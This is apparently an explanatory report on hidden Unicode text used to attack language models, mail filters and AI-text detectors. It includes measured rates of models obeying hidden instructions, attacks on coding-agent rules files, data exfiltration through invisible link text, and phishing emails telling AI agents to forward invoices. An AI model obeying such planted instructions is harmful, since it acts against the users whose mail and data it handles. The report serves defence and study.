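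Older kinds of spoofing deceive people through the visible text, such as a look-alike address that appears to be a bank's or a comment that appears to be working code. Tag characters can hide instructions in text whose visible part is accurate, so reading it carefully gives no protection. The hidden instructions work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of tokens. In an example from AWS, a user asks an email assistant for a summary, and the assistant might also delete the inbox if one of the emails contains a hidden request to do so.

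The technique also undermines the common safeguard of having a person check what a model receives or does. Rehberger points out that people forward, copy and approve text without knowing what else it contains. Cisco was concerned about websites where users share prompts, since anyone who copies a prompt also copies any invisible text in it.

### How often models follow hidden text

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026), an independent researcher, measured how often models follow such instructions. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't, whereas this test uses text that models can read and people can't see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and added hidden instructions to give a particular wrong answer. The request was harmless, so the test measures whether a model follows hidden text at all, not whether hidden text can make it do something dangerous.

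The hidden text used either tag characters or zero-width characters. Graves tested each kind with three system prompts, which hold an operator's standing instructions to the model. One gave no hint, one noted that certain hidden characters were present, and one gave complete rules for decoding them. A fourth version combined the complete rules with more aggressive hidden text. With a control that had no hidden text, this made nine versions of each question, or 270 cases in total. Graves ran each case at least three times on each of five models, both with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs. An output counted as following the hidden text only if it gave the hidden answer and not the correct one.

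| Model | Followed hidden text, no tool | Followed hidden text, with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The code tool made such a difference because a model could write a short program to convert the hidden characters into ordinary text, rather than work out the letters from its tokens.

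These percentages are averages, and three quarters of the cases behind them included a hint. Without a hint, models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tool, and between 0% and 11% when they had one. With both a hint and the tool, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. The high figures therefore measure models' ability to decode hidden text after the operator has explained how. An attacker who sends an email or publishes a web page cannot add a hint to the operator's system prompt. Graves describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker supplies a tool whose description becomes part of the prompt and could include the hint.

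The figures without hints are the relevant ones for emails and web pages, and 11% is still a high success rate against an agent that reads mail from strangers. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 20 messages would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once against the most susceptible combination. But a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to forward someone's mail than one to give a wrong answer to a trivia question.

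Graves also compared harmless wording with aggressive wording, in which the hidden text told the model to ignore all its earlier instructions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 followed the aggressive wording less often than the harmless wording (23.9% against 32.0% for Opus, and 6.1% against 11.8% for GPT-5.2), but Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often (59.6% against 43.7%). The comparison is not fair because the aggressive wording always came with complete decoding rules, while a third of the harmless cases had no hint. The aggressive wording therefore probably reduced compliance in Opus and GPT-5.2 by more than these figures show, and the hints alone might explain the increase for Sonnet.

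The models also differed in which hidden characters they could use. One followed almost none of the instructions in tag characters but about a fifth of those in zero-width characters, while others did better with tag characters. Graves suspects that differences between the companies' tokenizers are the cause but did not inspect them. When an application switches to another company's model, its old filter may not cover the right characters.

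All five models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies have since released better ones. Comparable measurements of the newer models are lacking. They are probably better at decoding hidden text and also better trained to distrust it, so it is hard to guess whether the rates have risen or fallen.

### Files that coding agents trust

When a coding agent starts work on a project, it usually reads a rules file, which is an ordinary text file of instructions such as which style to follow and which commands to run. Skill files are similar but cover one kind of task. Programmers share both kinds of file, and many install them without much thought because they look like documentation.

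Hidden text is more dangerous in an agent's rules file than in an email. A developer can train or instruct an agent to treat an email as material to summarize, not as instructions. But an agent is supposed to obey its rules file, so this defense doesn't protect against a hidden line there. According to Knostic, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated such an attack on two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and called it the Rules File Backdoor.

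GitHub (2025) announced a warning on May 1, 2025, for any file on its website that contains hidden Unicode text, and referred to Pillar's report in the announcement. The notice says that such text can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI". It advises users to open the file in an editor that displays the hidden characters and check whether they are necessary. Like GitHub's banner for bidirectional controls, the warning may never reach an agent that downloads the file directly.

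Ordinary source files can also carry hidden instructions. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Amazon's coding assistant followed instructions written in tag characters in a file it had been asked to explain. The flaw could let an attacker run commands on the programmer's computer. Rehberger reported it to AWS on July 5, 2025, and recommended that Amazon remove the characters from all input, watch for suspicious Unicode, and fix the separate weakness that let injected text run commands. Fixing that weakness matters even if the filter works, since an attacker could also write the instructions in visible letters and hope that nobody reads the file.

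A strict filter causes few problems for rules and skill files, because they are short, belong to the project, and rarely need invisible characters. A project can reject every change that adds a tag character to such a file, with an exception for the three flags if anyone wants them. As with identifiers, its maintainers can ask for a clean version.

### Hidden text in a model's output

Models can write tag characters as well as read them, so an attacker can use them to extract data from a system. Suppose an assistant has access to a user's private mail and also reads a malicious document. Instructions in the document could cause the assistant to encode some of that mail as invisible tag characters in the address of a link in its answer. The link would look normal to the user, and clicking it would send the hidden data to the server it leads to.

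Graves recounts that Rehberger used hidden hyperlinks to demonstrate a leak of this kind from Microsoft Copilot in August 2024. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* describes outgoing text as the route people forget. Many filters check only the model's input. Rehberger had recommended from the start that applications remove tag characters from both prompts and responses.

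Removing tag characters from responses is fairly easy because web addresses have no legitimate use for them. But this stops only leaks that use invisible text. An assistant can also put private data into a link in ordinary letters, perhaps behind a short label that hides the full address. Allowing the assistant to link only to approved domains would prevent both kinds of leak.

### The invoice emails of October 2026

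In March 2024, Robust Intelligence found little evidence that anyone except security researchers was using the technique, but predicted that criminals would "almost certainly" adopt it. Criminals did later use tag characters in email, though not always to hide prompts. Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden prompts and found a wave of phishing messages, beginning in February 2026, that used the characters to get past mail filters. Most of the real prompt injections in email were also aimed at filters. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that nearly all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen aimed to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless.

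On October 7, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants.

Sublime Security observed a more specific case on October 22 and published its report four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which were a standard invoice fraud. The attacker posed as the founder or chief executive of the target company, invented an earlier conversation, and asked the company's financial controller to pay a cybersecurity firm about $88,000, saying that a 10% discount was about to expire.

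The attackers also hid an instruction in the emails, writing it in tag characters in a part of the message formatted to be invisible. The instruction was for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to an address at the target company that looked like part of its accounts-payable process. The attackers did not ask the agent to pay anybody. They apparently hoped that the invoice would look more routine coming from a colleague's mailbox, or that an automatic process would pick it up.

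Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the attack and advised the user to report it. This is the most recent test of hidden tag characters on real attack material, but it doesn't yield a rate. A model that never mentioned the text may have been unable to read it or may have ignored it, or other software may have removed the text before the model received the email. Trent describes what the attackers requested but reports no case in which an agent did it. He regards such attacks as still experimental and expects them to grow as more companies let agents act on email.

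A filter that only deletes tag characters can miss instructions hidden in other ways. It would have removed this instruction, which the attackers also hid by formatting it as white text one pixel high. If they had relied on the formatting alone, the filter would have found nothing, and the model would have received the instruction in plain English.

### Who should remove the characters?

In September 2025 another security company, FireTail, reported to Google that its Gemini assistant accepted hidden text in tag characters. In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, according to Cyber Security News. Gemini caused the most concern because it can read a user's email and calendar. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, the researcher who ran the tests, describes a calendar invitation with a title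 that looks like "Meeting" to the user but includes hidden text, which Gemini also receives when it reads the event out.

Google told FireTail that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". The quotes come from FireTail's account of the correspondence, not from a public statement by Google. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records that Google declined to fix the flaw.

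Google's view has some merit. If Gemini repeats a false claim from an invitation, the harm comes when the user believes it. A sender can make the same claim in visible letters, so removing tag characters wouldn't stop people from lying in emails.

A user who doubts a visible claim can open the message or invitation and check it. If the claim is in tag characters, the user finds nothing unusual and may conclude that Gemini knows something from another source. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google placed the responsibility on the end user, who is the only party unable to see the problem. Google's argument also applies only to an assistant that just reports to a person. Once an assistant can forward messages or change a calendar, an attacker no longer has to persuade anyone. Filtering tag characters takes so little effort that Google's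 refusal is hard to justify, even if the reports overstated the danger.

A similar dispute concerns the companies that make models and those that build products on them. Cyber Security News lists Claude among the assistants that removed the characters, yet Graves found that Claude models could read them. These results can both be true because FireTail tested the public assistant, while Graves sent text to the models through the developer API. The assistant may have a filter that the API lacks.

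Developers who don't know this may assume that the model's maker has dealt with the problem. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that many applications are vulnerable when they use models that support invisible instructions. One was Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, and Sourcegraph then fixed the vulnerability. Rehberger had described the same weakness in Google's coding agent, Jules, a few days earlier.

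A filter at the model maker would protect every application at once, including those whose developers have never heard of tag characters. But some customers need the original text. A company that uses a model to analyze suspicious emails, for example, would lose evidence. The model maker also can't tell which parts of a prompt came from the user and which came from a stranger's web page, though the application usually can. The model maker could reasonably remove the characters by default and let customers turn the filter off. AWS and Cisco both address their advice to application developers, who can't currently rely on anyone else to remove the characters.

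### Which filters work

Tag characters are among the easiest hidden characters to remove, because their only current use is in certain flag emoji. Both AWS and Cisco recommend a short program that deletes the whole block before the text reaches the model. This turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS considers unimportant for most businesses. A slightly longer program could keep the exact sequences for those three flags and delete every other tag character.

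A filter that removes tag characters can still fail in Java, which stores each one as two halves. AWS found that when a popular single-pass filter deleted a character, stray halves on either side of it could join to form a new tag character in text the application treated as clean. AWS's version repeats the process until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves. Python doesn't join halves this way, so one pass is enough there. A developer who copies a one-pass filter from Python to Java can therefore lose the protection without noticing.

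An application can also block a suspicious message instead of cleaning it. Blocking preserves the evidence and stops the attacker from trying again with the remaining text, but it makes false alarms matter more. Cisco's sample detection rule looks for more than ten tag characters, so two of the three flags in one message would trigger it. For email, cleaning the model's copy and sending the original to a security team seems better than either method alone.

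The filter has to cover every route into the model, including web pages, uploaded files, tool descriptions and an agent's stored notes. trackr.live warns that developers can't be certain that the result of testing one route applies to another. For example, other researchers have shown that Claude interpreted hidden tags in its tool descriptions, even though the public assistant seemed to remove them from chat messages.

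A filter that removes every tag character still lets other invisible characters through. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested a related method that hides text behind an ordinary emoji. Gemini followed the hidden instruction, and Grok did so on the second attempt, while Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude did not. DeepSeek had failed the earlier test with tag characters. Developers can't simply delete every invisible character, because some languages and many emoji need them. Graves recommends looking for suspicious sequences instead. A hundred invisible characters in a row would be suspicious, though a single joiner between two letters is normal.

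A fixed list of characters is less reliable when a model can run code. Without a code tool, a model can follow hidden text only if its tokenizer and training happen to make the characters readable. There are probably few such cases, and researchers can find them and add them to a list. But if a model with a code tool has a reason to look for a message and some idea of the rule, it can write a program to decode characters it could never have interpreted on its own. The list would then have to include every character that might carry a message, including some that ordinary text needs.

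The tool can also bypass the filter. An application may clean the text that goes into the prompt but leave the original file on disk, where the agent's programs can open it. If one of those programs decodes a hidden message, the model receives it in ordinary letters, which a filter for unusual characters won't catch. Applications should therefore clean files before the agent's tools can open them, and should treat a tool's output with as much suspicion as the original document. Graves also suggests flagging programs that appear to decode Unicode. That could work for an email assistant, which has little reason to write such a program, but a coding agent would trigger the flag during normal work.

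Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that prompt injection has no complete technical solution, and recommends limiting what an agent can access and requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions. These measures don't depend on detecting the hidden text. An agent without permission to forward mail could not have carried out the instruction in the October invoices. If the agent can forward mail but must ask first, its request should show the recipient's address and the reason for forwarding, because the user can't see either in the displayed email.

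## Phishing filters and detectors of AI-written text

A classifier often processes a text before its intended reader sees it. Mail filters control whether a message reaches the inbox, and detectors of AI-written text give a teacher or website an estimate of whether a machine wrote an essay or review. Both divide text into tokens, so invisible characters and look-alike letters can cause them to misclassify a text even when a person notices nothing.

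### Tag characters inside ordinary words

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft discovered the phishing wave that began in February 2026. Microsoft's researchers had written a detection rule to find emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The first version flagged every message that contained a tag character.

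That rule was too broad because it also flagged legitimate emails with the emoji flags of England, Scotland or Wales, which contain tag characters. The researchers changed the rule to exclude the three flags. Most of the remaining matches were also harmless. They came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. These matches were rare enough that a large increase would stand out.

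The signature matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million on February 9. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that Microsoft also gives a high of over 2.3 million on February 11, but that figure comes from a chart of only the first days. About 96% of the matches belonged to one campaign, which offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders almost stopped at weekends. Their volume declined from March and dropped sharply after May 15.

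In a sample of the emails, the researchers found that the senders had put an invisible tag character inside words common in financial scams, such as "funding", rather than hiding instructions. People still saw the ordinary word, but a filter that searched for the exact string would find no match. A machine-learning classifier might also miss the word, because the extra character breaks up a familiar token.

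Putting invisible characters in phishing emails is an old technique. DShield's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes it as quite common and mentions the soft hyphen in particular. The 2026 campaign was unusual for its size and for its use of tag characters, which had become well known through research on attacks against AI.

### Normalizing before matching

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". A filter should remove or convert invisible characters before it compares a message with keywords or other patterns. This step does more than the four Unicode normalization forms, which leave tag characters in place.

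Microsoft considers tag characters a strong warning sign because they are very rare in ordinary email, so the filter should record them before deleting them. The gateways and researchers show that tag characters do not prove fraud, so Microsoft's most precise rule combines them with the campaign's typical sender names.

Microsoft's mail filter, Defender, can also use OCR to read the visible text from an image of the message, as in the 2021 tests on translation models. Microsoft does not report how many of the phishing emails this step caught or how often it misread ordinary ones.

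Even perfect normalization only ensures that a filter treats a disguised message the same as an undisguised one. The senders distributed their emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. An ActiveCampaign spokesperson told Microsoft that the company had tested the technique and that its moderation system gave the same verdicts with and without the invisible characters. The spokesperson also said it treated heavy use of them as suspicious. Yet the campaign ran on the platform for months. If the system already worked this way in February, it would presumably have let through many of the same loan offers without the invisible characters too.

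### What the 99% figure covers

According to Microsoft, filtering layers that did not depend on directly detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers check the reputation of the sender and any links, whether the message passes authentication, and whether it impersonates a brand. They also include machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. TNW concluded that the evasion had failed.

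The figure is reasonable evidence that a filter with several layers can still work when an attacker disguises the text. But this campaign was fairly easy to recognize without reading the text, because about 92% of its emails came from a single block of network addresses and the sender domains recombined a small set of financial words. A filter would have much less of this evidence if a fraudster wrote from one hijacked account with a good reputation.

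It is hard to tell from the 99% figure how much normalization helped. Defender may have cleaned the text before the machine-learning classifiers received it, in which case normalization contributed to the result. Or the classifiers may have received the raw text and recognized the emails anyway. Running the same classifiers on the same emails with and without cleaning would show whether normalization made a difference, but Microsoft reports no such test.

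It also doesn't show what happened to the rest. One percent of the peak volume would be about 23,700 messages in a day, though the tag-character signature may have caught some of those. Microsoft sells Defender, chose which figure to publish, and doesn't break it down by layer. The figure doesn't cover people who use other mail filters. The senders kept using the characters for about three months, perhaps because some of those filters let the emails through or because the characters took no effort to add.

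### How detectors of AI-written text work

Some detectors of AI-written text are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Zero-shot detectors need no such training. They use a language model to measure how predictable each token is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text.

A detector of AI-written text scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating, so researchers often choose a threshold that flags only 1% or 0.1% of human-written texts and measure the share of machine-written texts the detector catches.

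Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a detector on 1.55 million English texts and tested whether normalization protects it. Their program makes five changes, in this order:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Replaces Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and styled look-alikes with ordinary Latin letters |
| 2 | Converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to ASCII |
| 3 | Applies NFKD, removes the accents, and recombines what is left with NFC |
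| 4 | Deletes Unicode's "format" characters, which include zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and bidirectional controls |
| 5 | Reduces repeated spaces to one |

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector against look-alike letters, which deceived it 41% of the time. NFKC normalization left that rate unchanged, while a table of look-alikes reduced it to 2%.

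The fourth step would also remove the tag characters from the phishing emails. The program suits English, where losing the accent from "café" does little harm, but its first step would damage Russian or Greek text. Mady and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to other languages.

### Normalizing at training or at inference

A developer can normalize a detector's training texts, the texts it later classifies (at "inference"), or both. Mady and colleagues tried each combination on RAID, a public collection of human and machine writing. RAID contains each text in its original form and in eleven altered versions, with changes such as look-alike letters, zero-width spaces, misspellings and paraphrases. The final test had 672,000 texts, and the researchers never saw the correct answers. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

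| Training text | Text at inference | All texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Normalizing text at inference helped both detectors, but normalizing the training data removed useful examples. Reversing the look-alike letters or zero-width spaces in an altered text makes it identical to the original, and the usual deduplication step then discards it. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The remaining training data contained no examples of these alterations for a detector to learn from.

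Nearly all the differences between the detectors came from two of the eleven alterations:

| Defense | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized training, raw text at inference | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw training, raw text at inference | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw training, normalized text at inference | 96.98% | 96.98% |

Mady and colleagues emphasize the improvement from the first row to the last, but this combines the effects of training on altered examples and normalizing text at inference. For a detector already trained on altered examples, normalization added only about 11 and 23 percentage points. Many developers have no such examples in their training data, so their detectors probably start closer to the first row and have more to gain.

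The researchers trained each version only once. When both detectors received normalized text, the one trained on raw text scored about two points higher (96.6% against 94.5%). That difference could be chance, because three training runs of the same design differed by as much as 10.68 points in a separate check. The 15-point loss from omitting normalization at inference is harder to attribute to chance, since a detector trained only on clean text was not trained on altered words.

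Suppose a developer trains a detector on normalized text, and a later software update accidentally skips normalization. The detector still catches about 95% of unaltered machine writing, so a test on ordinary text would not reveal the loss in performance on altered text. To notice it, the developer needs to include altered texts in the test. Training on raw text makes the detector less dependent on normalization, because the raw collection contains both the altered and the clean versions.

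### What normalization cannot repair

In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) tested the same remedy on Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two language models. They also used RAID, but with a stricter threshold intended to flag only 0.1% of human texts.

| Machine-written text | Caught without normalization | Caught with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 4.2% | 56.3% |
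| Zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| All texts, altered or not | 41.3% | 50.5% |

Normalization raised the detection rate, but not to the 75.5% that Binoculars achieved on unaltered texts. Much of the remaining gap could be chance, because each group contained different texts and only about 50 of them.

Binoculars wrongly flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both with and without normalization. Normalizing a document took 0.8 milliseconds, out of about a third of a second for the whole analysis.

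Normalization didn't help with changes to the words themselves. With or without it, Binoculars caught 45.9% of paraphrased texts and 14.5% of those in which synonyms had replaced some words. Cui and colleagues therefore added a small trained classifier for each section of a website, such as reviews or recipes. This raised the overall share of machine-written texts caught from 50.5% to 55.5%.

The look-alike table also rewrites some characters in human writers' web addresses, computer code and names. Exempting addresses, code and numbers from the conversion did not change the detections or the false alarms. The conversion could still break a link if the website published the cleaned text, so only the detector should receive the cleaned text.

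### False accusations against human writers

Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the machine-written texts, although human writing can also contain unusual characters. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, object that formatting and grammar tools also alter human text. They made the same changes to human and machine texts from two collections and ran nine detectors on both. At the thresholds used, each detector flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts.

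When zero-width characters were added to human texts, a detector that measures only the predictability of text flagged 98% of the texts in one collection and all 1,440 in the other as AI-written. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively. Using a better language model did not necessarily help. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts in the first collection when it used a small language model, but 99.9% when it used a larger one that performed better on clean text.

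The usual test, which alters only the machine-written texts, would have hidden the problem. Researchers often report the probability that a detector gives a machine-written text a higher score than a human-written one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the simple detector, this probability rose from 0.75 on clean text to nearly 1 when Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to only the machine-written texts. It fell to 0.58 when they altered both kinds of text, because the detector had mostly been detecting the characters.

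The results for Binoculars also differ between the two studies. Zero-width characters made it miss nearly all the machine-written texts in Cui and colleagues' tests, but Shill and Nandi found that it still caught 80% of them. Both teams used the same pair of language models and texts from RAID, but they may have processed different amounts of each text, since the extra characters add many tokens. Developers therefore can't assume that invisible characters always help cheaters or always harm honest writers.

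Cleaning the text prevented both errors. Shill and Nandi removed the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. This exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters and reduced the simple detector's false alarm rate from 98% to 1%.

The Unicode Consortium's full confusables table replaced more of the look-alikes than the small table did, but it changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small table. With the full table, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human texts, while the small table caused no such increase. One reason is that the full table turns some look-alikes of capital I into a lowercase l, which gives the detector a misspelled word. The comparison unfairly favors the small table, because it covers the letters that RAID's alterations use, and a real attacker might choose others.

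### When the filter and the model receive different text

People read the phishing emails and the essays, and normalizing the classifier's copy doesn't affect what they see. But when a language model is the final reader, a filter may approve one version of a text while the model receives another.

Deleting tag characters or using OCR gives a mail filter the text a person would read, but an AI assistant may receive more than that. The October 2026 invoice emails, for example, contained an instruction hidden in tag characters. If a filter deletes all tag characters so that it can recognize words like "funding", it also deletes the hidden instruction before its classifier evaluates the email. An AI assistant that later opens the original email receives an instruction that the classifier never checked. OCR also misses the instruction, because the hidden text doesn't appear in the image.

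The opposite error occurs when the filter receives raw text that it can't interpret but the model can. Large models can often recover the meaning of heavily altered text, but a filter is usually a much smaller model because it has to check every message quickly. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes this weakness in classifiers that screen for prompt injection, which can miss disguised instructions that the model behind them can still interpret.

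Two models can also split the same characters into different tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of two safety classifiers on 100 random sequences, and one produced about 1.7 times as many tokens as the other. The difference may be smaller for ordinary sentences, but developers still can't assume that a filter and a model receive the same tokens.

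Token count matters because many classifiers have a length limit. Mady and colleagues' detector takes at most 512 tokens, and look-alike letters increased the number of tokens about fourfold. Without normalization, the detector would cover only about a quarter as much of an altered document as of a clean one. A language model with a much higher limit could still receive the whole document.

### Giving both the same text

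The simplest remedy is to clean the text once and give the same copy to the filter and the model. Microsoft recommends normalizing email as the mail filter does before passing it to any AI assistant. In the invoice example, the assistant would then get the email without the hidden instruction.

An application must clean text before the filter checks it, because cleaning it afterwards can reassemble a word that the filter would have caught. Other steps, such as converting an attachment into text, can cause the same problem. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a general rule that an application should treat any transformed content as untrusted until a classifier has checked it again.

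Microsoft advises verifying that normalization and tokenization handle tag characters consistently between the filter and the model. This doesn't require identical tokenizers, which would be impractical when the filter and the model come from different companies. A developer can check this by sending test messages through the whole system and comparing the text that reaches each model. The test should cover every route, because an assistant may fetch the original email from the mailbox even if the filter produced a clean copy.

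Making a shared clean copy still removes evidence, so the system should log which characters it deleted, how many, and where they were. An investigator could use this log to distinguish a few joiners in an emoji from a long hidden message. The log should store code points as visible numbers, because storing the characters themselves would pass the hidden message to any AI assistant that later analyzed the log.

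A classifier can also use the difference between the raw and the normalized text as evidence. The detector of AI-written text in *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) normalizes the text, measures how much this changes its characters, vocabulary and meaning, and gives these measurements to a classifier along with the original text. Under attacks such as paraphrasing, it caught 82.6% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 48.8% for a detector simply trained on altered examples.

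This result is weak evidence about hidden characters. Unicode normalization does not change a paraphrase written in ordinary letters, so the improvement probably had another cause. The test portion also contained only about 109 original human texts, so a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to roughly one text.

*Broken-Token* proposes using a low average number of characters per token as a warning sign. Tokenizers split unusual text into many short tokens, so a low average suggests that someone may have disguised the text, and the check doesn't require a list of suspicious characters. Because it averages over the whole text, it could easily miss a single altered word in a long email. It could also raise false alarms for languages that the tokenizer normally splits into short tokens.

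The weight a classifier should give an invisible character depends on what it is classifying. A mail filter can treat a tag character inside the word "funding" as suspicious, because honest senders have almost no reason to put one there. An invisible character in an essay may have come from the student's word processor and is not evidence of who wrote the sentences. A detector of AI-written text should therefore remove the character without counting it against the student.

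## Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Some language models handle altered text much better than others. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Qwen models solved many math problems full of invisible characters, while Llama models could hardly handle them. The tokenizers may be one reason, but the two families also differ in training data, size and design. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers and gave them all the same altered questions. They presented this work, TokSuite, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

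### How the comparison works

Each model uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 and has about one billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text: 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

Training normally starts from random values, which can affect the result. To give all the models the same start, the researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and assigned each string on it a single starting vector. If two tokenizers have "dog" as a token, it starts with the same vector in both models.

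In the results, each model is named after the well-known model its tokenizer comes from. "GPT-4o" here means a small new model with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so its results do not describe OpenAI's own model.

The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of text. ByT5's tokenizer turns every byte into a token, so its model received 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer received 471. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text. Altered questions then caused average losses of 23% to 25%, compared with 22% to 26% before.

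The test has 4,941 multiple-choice items. Its core is 40 easy English questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated these into the other four languages and then altered them in ways that occur in real text. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The researchers chose questions that most of the models answered correctly, so a wrong answer to an altered version probably results from the alteration.

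The loss is relative to each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% has a loss of 10%. A negative loss means the model did better on the altered questions.

### What the tokenizers do with unusual characters

Ten of the fourteen tokenizers apply no Unicode normalization. Two use NFC, one uses NFD and one uses NFKC. The table shows seven of the fourteen.

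| Tokenizer | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Normalization | Characters missing from the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | None, each byte is a token | 259 | None | Cannot occur |
| TokenMonster | Its own "ungreedy" method | 32,000 | NFD | Ignored, or split into bytes |
| GPT-2 | Byte-pair encoding | 50,257 | None | Split into bytes |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | None | "Unknown" token |
| Llama 3.2 | Byte-pair encoding | 128,256 | None | Split into bytes |
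| Qwen 3 | Byte-pair encoding | 151,646 | NFC | Split into bytes |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | NFKC | Split into bytes, or "unknown" token |

WordPiece joins symbols as byte-pair encoding does, but chooses the pairs that most improve the fit to the training text. Unigram starts with a very long list of strings and removes those that contribute least to that fit.

Two entries in the last column are uncertain because the paper's appendix is inconsistent. TokenMonster probably splits unknown characters into bytes, since it uses an average of 7.74 tokens per Farsi word, almost the same as ByT5 (7.72).

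These choices have different effects on the three kinds of character most common in spoofing:

- **A look-alike letter** survives every normalization form and, except with ByT5, usually changes how the tokenizer divides the word, as in the earlier "dogs" example.
- **A styled letter**, such as a double-struck P, becomes an ordinary P under NFKC, so XGLM's model receives the usual tokens. NFC and NFD, the only other forms these tokenizers use, leave it alone. With byte fallback it can take up to four tokens.
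- **An invisible character**, such as a zero-width space, survives normalization, but mBERT's and XGLM's tokenizers have a separate step that removes or replaces it. ByT5's turns it into three bytes, and the rest keep it as a token, which also splits the word around it.

An "unknown" token can erase a whole word, not just the unusual character in it. mBERT's tokenizer turns the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into a single unknown token but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two pieces from its vocabulary, so the model gets more information from the misspelling than from the correct word.

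### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows losses for nine of the tokenizers, with the average for all fourteen in the last row.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy on unaltered English | Look-alikes, English | Invisible characters, Farsi | Invisible characters, Chinese | Unicode styling, English | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 88% | 9% | 18% | −6% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 95% | 3% | 19% | 3% | 11% | 22% |
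| ByT5 | 90% | 6% | 32% | −11% | 53% | 22% |
| mBERT | 93% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 14% | 23% | −3% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 13% | 23% | 13% | 53% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 | 95% | 11% | 38% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 12% | 30% | 3% | 59% | 26% |
| Aya | 97% | 28% | 23% | −14% | 58% | 26% |
| Average of 14 | 95% | 11% | 24% | −1% | 53% | 24% |

Look-alike letters did fairly little damage. XGLM's NFKC step can't explain its low loss of 3%, because NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic letters. Phi-3's tokenizer also did equally well with no normalization. The English part has an average of about 28 questions for each kind of change, so 3% is roughly one question, and all the tokenizers except Aya were within about three questions of one another.

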